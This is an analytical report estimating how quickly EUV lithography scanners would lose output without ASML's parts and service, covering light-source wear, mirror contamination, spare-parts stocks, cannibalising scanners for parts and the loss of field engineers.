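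TSMC could do the most reshuffling of this sort because it has the largest fleet. Memory makers could do less, because their fleets are smaller and they are expanding faster. ASML expects its system sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for makers of advanced logic chips. The newest generations of DRAM also use more EUV layers, partly to replace layers that once took several DUV exposures. A memory maker short of EUV scanners could go back to DUV for some of those layers if it had spare DUV capacity.

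Companies just entering the market would do worst, because a company that has not received its first scanner would have no EUV output after a cutoff. The JPMorgan note listed Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-factory project, among the customers that ASML is still developing.

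## How fast the light source wears out

With no new scanners, a fleet's output would fall as its existing machines deteriorated, and the trouble would probably start in the light source. In *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light*, Böwering and Meier (2020) identify the uptime of the drive laser and the lifetimes of the droplet generator and the collector as especially critical to keeping the source available. A collector loses reflectivity gradually, which slows the scanner, while a blocked droplet generator stops it.

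### How tin dulls the collector

The plasma throws off tin as fast ions that fly straight at the mirror, vapour that drifts through the chamber, and small particles that break away from the droplets. Wherever the tin deposit is more than a few nanometres thick, the mirror reflects almost no EUV light.

ASML's main defence is hydrogen, which fills the chamber at about 100 pascals, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, explains what it does. The gas slows the ions before they hit the mirror, and its flow away from the mirror carries off some of the vapour. The heat and radiation of the plasma also split hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror's surface:

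Sn + 4H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas, so pumps can remove it. The mirror therefore cleans itself as long as tin arrives slowly enough.

Some tin still gets past the hydrogen. More hydrogen would stop more tin ions, but it would also absorb more EUV light, and designers usually accept losing no more than 20% to 30% of the light. The plasma also heats the hydrogen between itself and the mirror, which thins the gas where it is most needed to stop tin.

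Stannane can also break up again before the pumps remove it, which puts the tin back. Fomenkov and colleagues write the net cleaning rate as

net rate = rate of stannane formation × (1 − share redeposited)

Stannane breaks down more readily on surfaces that already have tin on them, so tin comes off the mirror more slowly in a dirty chamber than in a clean one.

The worst contamination comes from the chamber walls. Tin builds up there, the drive laser's heat melts it, and drops as large as a millimetre can fall on the collector, which faces upward near the bottom of the chamber. Hydrogen can't clear a deposit thicker than several tens of micrometres in a reasonable time. Besides tin, *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator*, a TSMC patent (Tu, Chang and colleagues, 2021), lists ion damage, oxidation and blistering among the things that end a collector's life.

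When the collector mirror becomes too dull, engineers remove it and either clean it elsewhere with dry ice or chemicals or refurbish its surface. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) calls the collector an expensive consumable, which fairly describes how fabs treat it.

A fab that couldn't get replacements might recover some of its dull collectors by removing the tin on them. Böwering and Meier dripped molten tin onto silicon wafers up to six inches across, seeded the splats with grains of grey tin (a brittle form that develops in the cold) and chilled them to between −30 and −45 °C. The tin crumbled and came loose within 12 to 17 hours. Cooling to around −120 °C made whole splats peel off, and a jet of carbon-dioxide snow, used outside the vacuum chamber, removed them in seconds. The tests used flat wafers, not working collectors, and none of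 the methods would repair a damaged coating.

### How fast the light fades

ASML measures collector wear by the number of laser pulses. The table gives Fomenkov's 2019 figures for successive models, followed by a 2021 figure that ASML's Matthew Graham presented at a conference. Chen reported the 2021 figure in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a post on the SemiWiki forum.

| Scanner | Source power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to swap the collector |
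|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 watts | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 watts | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 watts | 0.15% | 28 hours |
| NXE:3400C | 250 watts | not given | under 8 hours |
| Scanners in use in 2021 | 250 watts | 0.05% | not given |

The wear rates above the last row are out of date. The loss per pulse fell by a factor of twelve while source power tripled. Individual machines could wear much faster than the figure for their model, though. In an earlier talk, *EUV Source for Lithography*, Fomenkov (2018) showed three collectors running at 250 watts that lost between 0.26% and 0.39% per billion pulses.

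ASML made the swap quicker by redesigning the chamber. Engineers once had to take apart a large part of the scanner to reach the collector mirror, but the NXE:3400C has a door for it. Cutress (2019) reports in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* that the swap takes 8 to 10 hours, down from 48. ASML's field engineers normally do the work, which includes restoring the vacuum and readjusting the scanner after the new mirror is fitted.

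The 2021 figure, which is still the newest public one for collector wear, is a 10% loss of reflectivity after 200 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that takes

200,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 4,000,000 seconds, or 46 days of firing

If the collector kept losing 10% of its remaining reflectivity every 46 days of firing, the fraction of light left after *n* such periods would be 0.9ⁿ. The light would fall to half after 6.6 periods, or about 305 days. If the collector instead lost the same absolute amount each period, the light would fall to half after 231 days.

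Either way, this is an extrapolation from the first 10%, and it may well be too optimistic. ASML measured sources that its engineers were maintaining. Without that maintenance, tin would keep building up on the chamber walls, where it can drip on the mirror, block the exhaust path and disturb the hydrogen flow. The loss per pulse would then rise over time. A fab could limit the buildup by cleaning the chamber itself, if it had people who knew how.

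Wear per day also depends on how often the source fires. According to Maas and colleagues, the NXE:3800E uses more droplets per second than its predecessor and has a new system for managing the tin. Its source exceeds 500 watts. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to an improved collector design, but its summary gives no wear rate.

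The 1,000-watt source now in development will need about 100,000 droplets a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. At the 2021 loss per pulse, its collector would lose 10% of its reflectivity in 23 days. ASML probably expects a slower loss, because the abstract of an ASML paper, reported by SemiWiki, says its next generation of sources, above 600 watts, should produce less troublesome debris.

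An early target for the most critical parts of the source was 30,000 hours, according to Fomenkov and colleagues. At 50,000 pulses a second, that would be 5.4 trillion pulses, after which a collector wearing at the 2021 rate would have 6% of its original reflectivity left. Collectors have improved a great deal, but they still have to be replaced as they wear out.

### Why output falls less than light

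A scanner with a dim collector can still print good wafers by moving them more slowly under the light. Just as a stronger source shortens only the exposure, and not the swapping and measuring around it, a dim collector lengthens only the exposure:

time per wafer = fixed overhead + exposure time

Exposure time is inversely proportional to the power of the light, so it doubles when the light halves.

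At 160 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 22.5 seconds. If half of that time is exposure, halving the light doubles exposure from 11.25 to 22.5 seconds and raises the total to 33.75 seconds per wafer. Output then falls by a third, to 107 wafers an hour.

The assumption that exposure takes half the time looks about right. Fomenkov's 2018 talk gives two results for the NXE:3400B at the same dose: 125 wafers an hour with about 200 watts of EUV light and 140 with 246 watts. If the overhead was the same in both tests, exposure took 52% of the time at the higher power. (The slide also gives 195 watts for the slower test, which would make it 46%.)

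Layers that need a higher dose would slow down more, because exposure takes up a bigger share of their time in the scanner. The last column below shows the same scanner at double the dose.

| Light remaining | Days of firing at the 2021 rate | Wafers per hour, rated dose | Wafers per hour, double dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 160 | 107 |
| 90% | 46 | 152 | 99 |
| 80% | 98 | 142 | 91 |
| 50% | 305 | 107 | 64 |
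| 25% | 609 | 64 | 36 |

When the light source falls to half its original power, the double-dose layer loses 40% of its output, compared with 33% for the layer at the normal dose. A fab whose scanners have worn unevenly could lose less output by running the high-dose layers on the brightest ones, but it would have to qualify each scanner for its new layer.

Each day of firing takes more than one calendar day, because the laser fires in bursts while the scanner exposes each field and pauses in between. In this example, it fires for half the time at first and for two thirds of the time once the light has halved. Reaching 305 days of firing would therefore take about 524 days of round-the-clock production, or 583 if the scanner is available 90% of the time. After one calendar year at that availability, a collector that began clean would deliver about 66% of its initial light, and the scanner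 would process 128 wafers an hour, a fifth fewer than at the start.

Most collectors would already have some tin on them on the day of a cutoff, so the average scanner would start partway down this curve. Fabs probably couldn't run scanners all the way down it, because tin builds up in patches and a patchy mirror can light the mask unevenly. Some scanners might therefore print bad wafers before they became too slow to be worth running. There is no public figure for where that limit lies.

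Fabs normally replace a collector well before they have to, because a slow scanner costs them more than a new collector. In a cutoff, they would keep each collector far longer. Collector wear alone would then cause output to decline gradually over a year or two, much as people expect it to in a cutoff.

### The droplet generator

The droplet generator is a heated tank of tin with a very fine nozzle. Inert gas pushes the molten tin through a filter and out of the nozzle as a thin jet. Vibrations break the jet into small droplets, and about a hundred of these merge in flight to form each droplet that the laser hits. The merged droplets travel at around 80 metres a second and must arrive within about two micrometres of the right spot.

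A speck of oxide or other dirt can block such a nozzle or knock the jet off course. The filter catches some of it. Fomenkov and colleagues credit recent gains in reliability largely to better materials and to keeping the tin free of contamination. More powerful sources make this harder because they need higher gas pressure to send the droplets faster and further apart, so that each plasma doesn't deform the next droplet.

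The droplet generator also runs out of tin. At 50,000 droplets a second, each 27 micrometres across, a source uses roughly 300 grams a day. Tin would be easy to find after a cutoff, although it has to be very pure. Refilling the generator used to require stopping the scanner.

The TSMC patent describes how to refill the generator with tin. The fab turns off the laser, depressurizes the tank, cools the generator, opens it and adds solid tin, all under vacuum and preferably with robot arms. It then closes the tank, removes oxygen and moisture, reheats the tin and restarts the laser. The patent shows that TSMC's engineers have studied the job closely, but it doesn't prove that TSMC works this way in production.

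ASML removed much of this downtime with the NXE:3400C, which can be refilled with tin while it runs. According to a visitor's account published in December 2019 by EUV Litho, a conference organiser, the droplet generator had until then been a major source of scanner downtime, but users could now add solid tin bars without depressurising the chamber. By February 2021, customers were using NXE:3400C scanners with the automated tin supply in volume production, according to *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for N5 HVM and beyond* (2021).

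Refilling doesn't renew the nozzle, so engineers still have to replace the generator from time to time. The latest public figure for a generator's life, from Fomenkov's talks of 2018 and 2019, is an average of more than 700 hours, or 29 days. ASML said it had cut maintenance time for the part by more than a factor of three, but didn't say exactly how many hours a replacement takes.

The 700-hour figure is old and probably too low for today's machines. Some of those runs may have ended because the tank was empty, which automatic refilling would have prevented. Before shipping the NXE:3800E, ASML ran reliability tests on its generator, chamber and drive laser for thousands of hours, but that is the total for the test programme, not the life of a single generator.

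Replacing one is a job for ASML's source engineers. ASML's job notice for an *EUV Technical Support Engineer* describes people who trace faults in the chamber and drive laser, replace critical hardware and then qualify the system within a set time. Whether a fab's own staff could take over this work is a separate question.

### The drive laser

TRUMPF's carbon-dioxide laser is the sturdiest of the three. Martin Sauter, TRUMPF's head of service for the lasers, says in Schilling's interview *The reliability of our products is crucial* that it is available over 99% of the time, which means less than 88 hours of downtime a year.

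That figure includes the benefit of constant support. Sauter describes the service work as mostly preventive. TRUMPF-trained ASML staff do more than 95% of it, and TRUMPF's specialists do the rest. TRUMPF's experts are available by phone within 30 minutes when ASML needs them. Parts and tools are kept at the fab, with a backup warehouse near ASML.

Availability of 99% is also a poor guide to how often a laser fails, because availability depends on repair time too. If the average repair takes 8 hours, a laser with 99% availability stops about once every 33 days. If it takes three days, the laser stops about once every 10 months. These two lasers would fare very differently after a cutoff. TRUMPF gives no replacement interval, and a fab would in any case replace modules and optics rather than the whole laser.

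Many parts of the laser can fail and stop it. A seed laser makes the pulse, which then passes through four amplifiers, each with its own power supply and cooling. Losing one amplifier would probably leave too little power for production. Mirrors then direct the beam to the tin droplets. *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) identifies the last of these mirrors and the collector as the optics most exposed to tin.

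In EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), TRUMPF promises that its new laser platform for the 1,000-watt source will be much easier to service, but a fab whose supply ends before the platform arrives won't benefit.

### Slow losses and sudden stops

The power of the light reaching the scanner is the product of several factors, so a 10% loss of laser power has the same effect as a 10% loss of collector reflectivity. Both losses together leave 81% of the light. An unsteady droplet stream can also reduce power before it fails completely, because the source holds back about 10% of its power to correct differences between pulses, and a less regular stream would need a larger reserve.

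Other failures stop the light source completely. A blocked nozzle means there is no plasma, however clean the collector is. A broken seed laser, a failed vacuum pump, or a loss of hydrogen or cooling water also shuts the source down. Slowing the wafer stage can't make up for any of these failures.

The droplet generator may limit output sooner than the collector. If generators fail at random after an average of 700 hours, and a fab has no spares and can't repair them, 36% of its scanners would still work after 30 days of continuous running, and 5% after 90 days. In the first 30 days, collector wear would have reduced the surviving scanners' light by only about 3%.

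The result depends heavily on how long the generators last. If today's generators last five times as long, an average of five months, 81% of the scanners would still be running after 30 days, 54% after 90 days and 8% after a year. Dead generators would still remove far more capacity in the first year than dim collectors. Without replacement generators, capacity would fall too quickly for the decline to be spread over two years.

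Assuming no spares at all is extreme, since fabs keep some parts on site. But it could plausibly explain how EUV scanners would quickly stop working without ASML's parts, as Bloomberg's unnamed sources claim. The fading of the collector doesn't explain such a quick failure.

Availability figures are indirect evidence of how often scanners need attention. ASML told SemiWiki in 2022 that the NXE:3600D was available about 93% of the time and the whole fleet a little under 90%. At 93%, a scanner is down for about 610 hours a year. If a typical stop lasted 8 to 24 hours, that would be 25 to 75 stops a year from all causes, including planned work. Many would be simple, but any of them could last indefinitely without the right part or engineer.

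A large fab's capacity would decline fairly smoothly even if each scanner stopped abruptly. In a fab with 100 scanners, each failure would remove 1% of the original capacity, and the failures would occur at random over weeks or months. A company with four scanners would lose a quarter of its original capacity with each failure.

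## Optics, spare-parts stocks and stripping machines for parts

The illuminator and projection mirrors wear much more slowly than the light source, and most should last for years after a cutoff. Stages, pumps and circuit boards are less predictable and can break at any time. The capacity lost to those breakdowns depends on how many spares a fab can get and whether it can take parts from scanners that have already stopped.

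### Why the mirrors last

Zeiss grinds and polishes each mirror, corrects its shape with an ion beam, and coats it with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Slides that EUV Litho published in 2021 show High-NA mirrors with a roughness of about 50 picometres, a quarter the width of a silicon atom. A fab couldn't make a replacement, so it would have to look after the mirrors it had.

Carbon is the main threat to the mirrors. The vacuum always contains traces of hydrocarbons, which settle on the mirrors, and EUV light turns them into a solid film. Each nanometre of film lowers a mirror's reflectivity by about 1%, according to *Characterization of carbon contamination under ion and hot atom bombardment* (2014). A nanometre on each of ten mirrors therefore removes roughly 10% of the light. *EUV optics lifetime*, a 2016 talk by Van Kampen from ASML's research department, equates this with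 a 10% loss of productivity. The real loss should be smaller, because dimmer light lengthens only the exposure. Tin does far more harm than the same amount of carbon. A fifth of one atomic layer of tin on each mirror has the same effect as five layers of carbon.

EUV light splits water vapour in the scanner into reactive fragments that oxidise the mirrors' protective caps and sometimes the layers beneath. Engineers can't bake the scanner to drive the water out. When ASML and Zeiss were developing an early test machine, Moors, Spee and colleagues warned in *Progress in EUV optics lifetime expectations* that, without countermeasures, carbon and oxidation would limit the optics' life to a few hours.

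The main countermeasure is hydrogen, as it is for the collector, but at only about 5 pascals, a twentieth of the pressure in the source (*EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) describes the arrangement). EUV light turns some of the gas into a thin plasma. Its atoms and ions carry the carbon off as methane,

C + 4H → CH₄

and they also pull oxygen back out of oxidised metal. The mirrors therefore clean themselves while the scanner is exposing wafers.

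At a hydrocarbon pressure that van Kampen gives as an example limit for a scanner, carbon on the mirrors would grow by about 0.01 nanometres a day. Without cleaning, ten mirrors would lose about 31% of the light in a year. *Comparison of H2 and He carbon cleaning mechanisms* (2013) gives faster rates, at which each mirror would lose its first 1% of light in 4 to 42 days. But fabs buy the hydrogen for cleaning from industrial gas companies, so losing ASML's support would not stop the cleaning.

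For heavier deposits, engineers can use a hydrogen radical generator, in which a hot tungsten filament splits hydrogen gas into single atoms. It removes about a nanometre of carbon a minute. *Miniature Plasma Source for In-Situ Scanner Cleaning* (2021) describes a small plasma source that cleans two to ten times as fast and puts about a twentieth as much heat into the surface. This cleaning takes minutes, though the scanner may have to stop for it.

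Some damage is permanent. Van Kampen found that hydrogen could fully restore an oxidised cap, but that deep oxidation left residues. Stray EUV light can also make the glass under the coating shrink or swell, which changes the mirror's shape. *Dynamics of H atoms surface recombination in low-temperature plasma* (2022) lists sputtering (the knocking away of atoms) and blistering of the coating as side effects of hydrogen plasma.

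That paper also gives the required life of projection optics as up to 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years of continuous use. No measured figure from fabs is public, but the age of the fleet is better evidence of how long the optics last. ASML had shipped 190 scanners by March 2023 and listed only 26 as decommissioned in spring 2026, so at least 164 of the 314 then in operation were at least three years old. ASML may have replaced mirrors in some of them, but most mirrors would probably survive a cutoff of a year or two.

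The main risk to the mirrors would be a careless repair. At low hydrocarbon pressures, carbon builds up on them in proportion to the pressure, which ASML keeps low through clean handling and a careful choice of materials. A pump seal or cable from another supplier might work well and still give off enough hydrocarbon vapour to dull every mirror nearby.

### If Zeiss stopped

Mirrors in working scanners wear out over years, but a stoppage at Zeiss would soon halt the supply of new scanners. In its annual report, ASML (2025) warns that if Zeiss could not maintain production for a prolonged period, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

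Scanner deliveries might continue for some months. According to Zeiss slides published by EUV Litho in June 2024, Zeiss had shipped more than 280 standard optical systems to ASML. Judging by delivery rates at the time, ASML had shipped about 250 scanners by then. The other 30 or so systems, equal to about seven months of deliveries, were presumably in machines under construction, in research machines or in stock. Seven months is an upper limit on the buffer at that date, since ASML could not have sold all of these systems.

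Zeiss is also ASML's only supplier of collectors, so a long stoppage would impair working scanners too, even if their other mirrors stayed reflective. Fabs would have only the collectors already in stock and any used ones that engineers could clean or refurbish without Zeiss.

### Parts that fail at random

Mirrors dull gradually, which gives a fab more warning than it gets with many other parts. Wafer and mask stages, vacuum pumps, wafer clamps and electronics tend to fail at random, so a part that has run for three years is about as likely to break tomorrow as one that has run for three months. Spare-parts planning usually relies on this approximation, although some components, such as pump bearings, do wear. ASML has not published failure rates for these parts on EUV scanners.

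Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues (2023) give the closest public figures in *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy*, which models one unnamed part that ASML had redesigned. Each old part failed 0.16 times a year, or about once every six years, and each new part 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. The researchers normalised the figures to protect ASML's data, so the rates show only how the calculation works.

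Even if each critical part fails only once in 50 years on average, a scanner with enough of them would probably stop within a year without repairs. Suppose a scanner has 100 kinds of critical part, and each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all 100 survive the year is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows how many of a real scanner's components can stop production on their own.

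Electronics become a problem more slowly, as suppliers stop making old components. ASML has spent about ten years redesigning circuit boards for its PAS 5500, a scanner from the early 1990s, to keep the machines running until at least 2035. The company says about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Lithography machines can therefore last for decades with their maker's help, but old ones need new engineering work as well as spares.

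### Where the spares are

ASML says it fulfils more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours and stores spares close to customers' machines. The figure covers all its products, and ASML does not give a separate one for EUV.

*Closing the Gap* (Stip, Aerts and van Houtum, 2022) describes ASML's spare-parts network. Two global warehouses receive parts from suppliers and restock local warehouses near the fabs. If the local warehouse doesn't have a part, ASML tries others in the same region, then warehouses further away and the global ones. As a last resort, it takes the part from one of its own factories, which disrupts production of new scanners.

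ASML keeps tens of thousands of different parts at more than 60 stock locations, according to *Master's student manages to make ASML spare parts supply chain 5 percent*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology. The central stock is in Veldhoven, and most of the other sites are near large customers, such as those in Taiwan. Outside logistics firms run the local warehouses, which have clean rooms for inspecting parts, according to a job advertisement on Randstad. TRUMPF stocks spares for its electronics in the same way as for its lasers.

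After a cutoff, a fab would have only the local stock and perhaps parts stored elsewhere in the country. For the eight warehouses in Stip and colleagues' test data, ASML's planning model predicted that local stock would meet between 91% and 99% of requests for the most frequently used parts, depending on the warehouse. For parts that customers requested fewer than five times a year, the range was 28% to 90%. The test used only a subset of warehouses and parts, but the pattern makes sense because it is expensive to keep a rarely used part in every country. A fab would therefore be most likely to lack the parts that rarely fail.

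The 24-hour figure measures how fast parts arrive, and a network can deliver quickly while holding very few parts. For expensive parts that rarely fail, a common policy is to keep one or two and order another whenever somebody uses one. This works well as long as the replacements arrive. In the simulation by Stip and colleagues, replacements took 6 to 29 days to reach local warehouses, and local stocks fell steeply in the first weeks because requests began before any replacements had arrived. They treated this drop as an artefact of starting the simulation, but it also shows, on a small scale, what a parts cutoff would do.

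ASML has worked for two decades to get more out of its spare-parts stocks. It had several hundred million euros' worth of spares in 2002, according to Cursor's *Plans for the perfect pit stop*, and a planning model it adopted in 2006 suggested it could cut the cost of spares in local warehouses by 30%. More recently, van der Haar, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2026), in *Industrializing deep reinforcement learning for operational spare parts inventory management*, helped ASML reduce critical shortages by more than 10%, partly by moving parts between warehouses before anyone asked for them. Even in 2018, when ASML had far fewer EUV scanners in the field, its network needed 150,000 parts shipments a year, or about 410 a day, according to DHL's *Focus on the details*.

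It is not publicly known whether chipmakers own any EUV spares. TSMC might, since its engineers do some of the routine maintenance. ASML says in its annual report that customers may do more of their own servicing or find other suppliers, but it does not mention stocks. Ownership would matter most under government controls, which could forbid ASML to hand over parts from its warehouse across the road from the fab. In a blockade of Taiwan, ASML would presumably release everything it had on the island. It also has factories in Linkou and Tainan in Taiwan and in Pyeongtaek in South Korea, which might hold some usable components.

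### How long a stock lasts

For any one part, a simple formula gives the average time until the shelf is empty:

years until run-out = spares in stock ÷ (machines × yearly use per machine)

If 100 machines each use two spares a year and there are 50 in stock, the stock lasts 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 years, or three months. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works for any part whose stock and rate of use are known.

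Run-out is the point at which the first scanner stops for lack of the part. How quickly the others stop depends on the failure rate. The table compares the invented example with the part studied by Neefs and colleagues, whose model had two spares for 100 machines. The comparison assumes random failures and no repairs.

| Part | Spares | Failures per machine per year | Stock lasts | Machines out of 100 still running a year after run-out |
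|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50 | 2 | 3 months | 14 |
| ASML part, old design | 2 | 0.16 | 6½ weeks | 85 |
| ASML part, new design | 2 | 0.02 | 1 year | 98 |

The old ASML part runs out first, but running out of the part in the invented example does far more damage. A fab preparing for a cutoff should therefore consider how often each part fails as well as which will run out first. To cover 100 machines for two years, it would need 400 of the part in the example, which fails twice a year in each machine, but only 32 of the old ASML part. A fab could plausibly buy 32, if ASML had them to sell. It would also want extra spares in case more parts fail than expected. With two spares of the old part, there is about a 15% chance that a third one fails within the first month.

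Repairing failed parts makes a stock of spares last longer. If a fab can restore half of its failed parts, the same stock covers twice as many failures, and if it can restore nine in ten, the stock covers ten times as many. But a part can't be used while it is away for repair. In the model by Neefs and colleagues, half of the failed parts are repairable and a repair takes four months on average, so the first repaired parts would mostly come back after the two spares had been used.

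ASML's normal supply of spares relies heavily on used parts. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives a reuse rate of 90% in 2025 for parts returned from the field and the factory, up from 88% a year earlier. Some of these parts have presumably never broken, because engineers often order a part and then don't need it. But ASML and its suppliers handle the repairs, so a full cutoff would end them along with the supply of new parts. If installed scanners get most of their spares through reuse, an estimate based only on how many new parts ASML makes for service would greatly overestimate how long stocks would last.

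### Taking parts from other scanners

When its spares run out, a fab can still take parts from scanners that have stopped for other reasons. This is called cannibalisation, and airlines do it with grounded aircraft. If one scanner has a broken stage and another has a broken clamp, the fab can repair the second with the clamp from the first.

Suppose each scanner has three critical parts, and that 80%, 90% and 95% of them survive a year. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that failures are independent and there are no spares. Without swapping, a scanner runs only if all three of its parts survive:

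0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684

About 68 of 100 scanners are still running after a year. With perfect swapping, the fab can put together as many complete scanners as it has units of the scarcest part, which is 80. If the same rates continue, the advantage grows:

| Scanners running out of 100 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 68 | 47 | 32 |
| Perfect swapping | 80 | 64 | 51 |

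Swapping helps far more when failures are spread over many kinds of part. In the earlier example of 100 parts that each have a 2% chance of failing in a year, only 13 of 100 scanners would survive the year without swapping. With perfect swapping, about 94 would, because the kind of part with the most failures would lose around six of its 100 units, compared with an average of two. If EUV scanners are closer to this example, random breakdowns would reduce a fleet's capacity only slightly in the first year, provided its engineers could move parts freely.

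Stripping scanners for parts helps much less with components that wear out in every scanner at about the same rate. If all the droplet generators in the light sources are near the end of their lives, one taken from a donor scanner is no better than the one it replaces. The light source would therefore still determine how fast the fleet declined, even if fabs were very good at swapping everything else.

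There is no public record of anyone stripping EUV scanners to keep others running. ASML does something similar with older machines. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) describes how it buys them back and reconditions either the whole machine or individual parts, refurbishing around 30 systems in a typical year. By late 2023 it had refurbished only DUV scanners. ASML says it designed its EUV scanners to be easy to refurbish too, but its own specialists would do that work, using test equipment that a fab may not have.

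Real swaps would fall short of the perfect case, partly because projection mirrors work as a set. Errors of a fraction of a nanometre in one mirror affect the whole image, so a mirror from another scanner may not match the others optically. In their slides, Van Schoot and colleagues list swappable single mirror modules as a feature of the High-NA design, along with a faster return to stable temperature and alignment after a repair. On a standard scanner, the fab might have to move the whole projection unit.

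Recalibration after a swap also takes time, because engineers have to let the temperature settle and qualify the scanner again. In the example with three parts, this would hardly matter. The fab would need only about 12 swaps in the year, and even at two months of lost production each, they would use up two scanner-years out of 80. With 100 kinds of part, there would be up to 200 swaps. These would use up about 8 scanner-years at two weeks each, which is tolerable, but 33 at two months each, a third of the fleet's capacity.

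Scanners also differ from one another. The Zeiss slides show that the optics changed between the NXE:3400, 3600 and 3800, and the light sources have changed too. Even scanners of the same model may not match, because ASML was making around 6,000 engineering changes a year across its products by 2018, according to DHL, and it installs many of them on machines already in fabs. If the 100 scanners in the example with 100 parts belonged to four incompatible models with 25 machines each, about 88 would still be running after a year instead of 94. This small difference would grow as parts got scarcer.

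Fabs could strip parts from scanners that were idle for lack of wafers, or from the 26 scanners that ASML listed as decommissioned, without losing any output. The decommissioned scanners are presumably old models, though, and it is unclear who has them or how complete they are.

Once a fab had to strip scanners that still worked, taking a stage from one to restart another would gain nothing unless the restarted machine was faster or printed a more valuable layer. Each move would also risk breaking the part or letting dirt into a clean machine.

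Ownership also limits swapping. TSMC could pool parts across the world's largest fleet, but only between fabs that could still ship to each other. Samsung and SK hynix compete in memory chips, so neither would readily give up a working stage to restart the other's scanner. In the example with 100 kinds of part, a company with only four scanners would usually still have three running after a year, because a second machine would stop only after two failures of the same kind of part.

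## Field engineers, software and repair by others

A spare part is useful only if somebody can fit it, realign the scanner and show that it prints properly again. ASML's engineers now do most of that work on EUV scanners. If they left, a fab's output would depend on how many faults its own staff could fix and how long each repair took.

### What ASML's engineers do

ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support, who look after thousands of machines of all types. Much of their work is planned maintenance. They replace parts such as droplet generators and collectors before they fail, and schedule the work around the fab's production. Diagnostic software helps them predict which part will fail next.

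When a scanner stops unexpectedly, engineers must first find out why. A fall in EUV power, for example, can come from the drive laser, the mirrors that steer its beam, the timing of the droplets or tin on the collector. Engineers at the fab check the machine's logs and follow ASML's procedures, then pass hard cases to specialists. ASML can also compare a faulty scanner with working ones at other companies. After a cutoff, a fab could compare it only with its own machines, which would handicap Micron much more than TSMC.

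Engineers calibrate the scanner after most big repairs. No two wafer stages move exactly alike, so engineers measure a new stage's errors and store corrections for them. A new collector sends light into the scanner at slightly different angles, so they have to realign the source. They then qualify the scanner again, as they would a new one.

Losing software updates would probably do less harm at first. Software doesn't wear out, and a fleet that receives no new hardware has less need of new versions. But existing bugs would remain, and the software might reject a part moved from one scanner model to another. It is not publicly known whether ASML's diagnostic tools need a live connection or an ASML login. If they do, a fab with the right part and a capable engineer could still be unable to finish a repair.

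Fab staff already do some maintenance. TSMC's joint service contract covers routine jobs, and ASML teaches customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines at training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Customers can also download manuals, computer-based courses and some software tools from an ASML website. A fab with a few weeks' warning could save copies of them all.

But ASML's own staff seem to do the most difficult EUV work. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML, in its dispute with the US government over a possible EUV scanner in China, said its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. ASML's staff and TRUMPF's specialists do all the service work on the drive lasers.

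### How long scanners would run without them

Suppose a scanner with 93% availability stops 50 times a year for about 12 hours each time, the middle of the range suggested earlier. It runs for 163 hours, or just under a week, between stops. If the stops came at random and nobody repaired anything, only about 1% of scanners would still be running after 30 days.

That extreme case is too pessimistic for a fab that keeps its staff. Some of the 50 stops are planned work that the fab could postpone, and many of the others are probably simple faults that its engineers could learn to fix.

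If the fab's engineers could fix everything but took longer than ASML's, availability would fall as follows:

| Average time per repair | Availability |
|---|---|
| 12 hours, as now | 93% |
| Twice as long | 87% |
| Five times as long | 73% |
| Ten times as long | 57% |

Even if every repair took five times as long, the fleet would keep almost four fifths of its normal running time. Repairs would get faster as the engineers gained experience, so output might dip in the first months and then partly recover until parts ran short.

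Faults that nobody at the fab can fix would do more damage than slow routine repairs. If each scanner stopped 50 times a year and the staff could not fix one fault in 50, only 36% of scanners would still be in use after a year. If they could not fix one in 500, about 90% would be. A fab preparing for a cutoff should therefore worry more about the rare faults that its engineers now pass to ASML's specialists than about the speed of routine repairs.

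There are no public figures on how many EUV faults need those specialists, so outsiders have to rely on informed people's predictions and on what happened to other machines that lost their makers' support.

### Three predictions

After reports in May 2024 that ASML could shut off TSMC's scanners remotely, Evertiq's *ASML*, a short article on an electronics news site, argued that a shut-off might not be necessary. It said that EUV scanners would stop working without "a small army of technicians", who would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan during an invasion. This agrees with Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but the article gave no evidence and did not say how soon the scanners would stop. It also assumed that the technicians would leave, although many of Taiwan's scanner technicians presumably live there.

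Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on technology policy and China, expected DUV scanners to decline more slowly. In April 2024, when Washington was pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML servicing some machines in China, a Reuters explainer carried by BusinessLIVE covered the case of a Chinese fab that had paid $60 million for one of ASML's best DUV scanners. Triolo described a decline over weeks or months, and said Chinese companies had generally found ways around such restrictions. Some of his clients would prefer milder controls, but his estimate doesn't obviously favour them.

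Reuters reported that Chinese engineers know how to operate the scanners and that a fab could hire those who had worked for ASML. Engineers could replace or repair some of the thousands of parts, but there was no known alternative to the specialised lenses and lasers. Most machines ASML had ever made were still in service, according to Reuters, but nobody had tried to run an advanced one without the company's help. Triolo's estimate remains untested because ASML kept servicing its DUV scanners in China.

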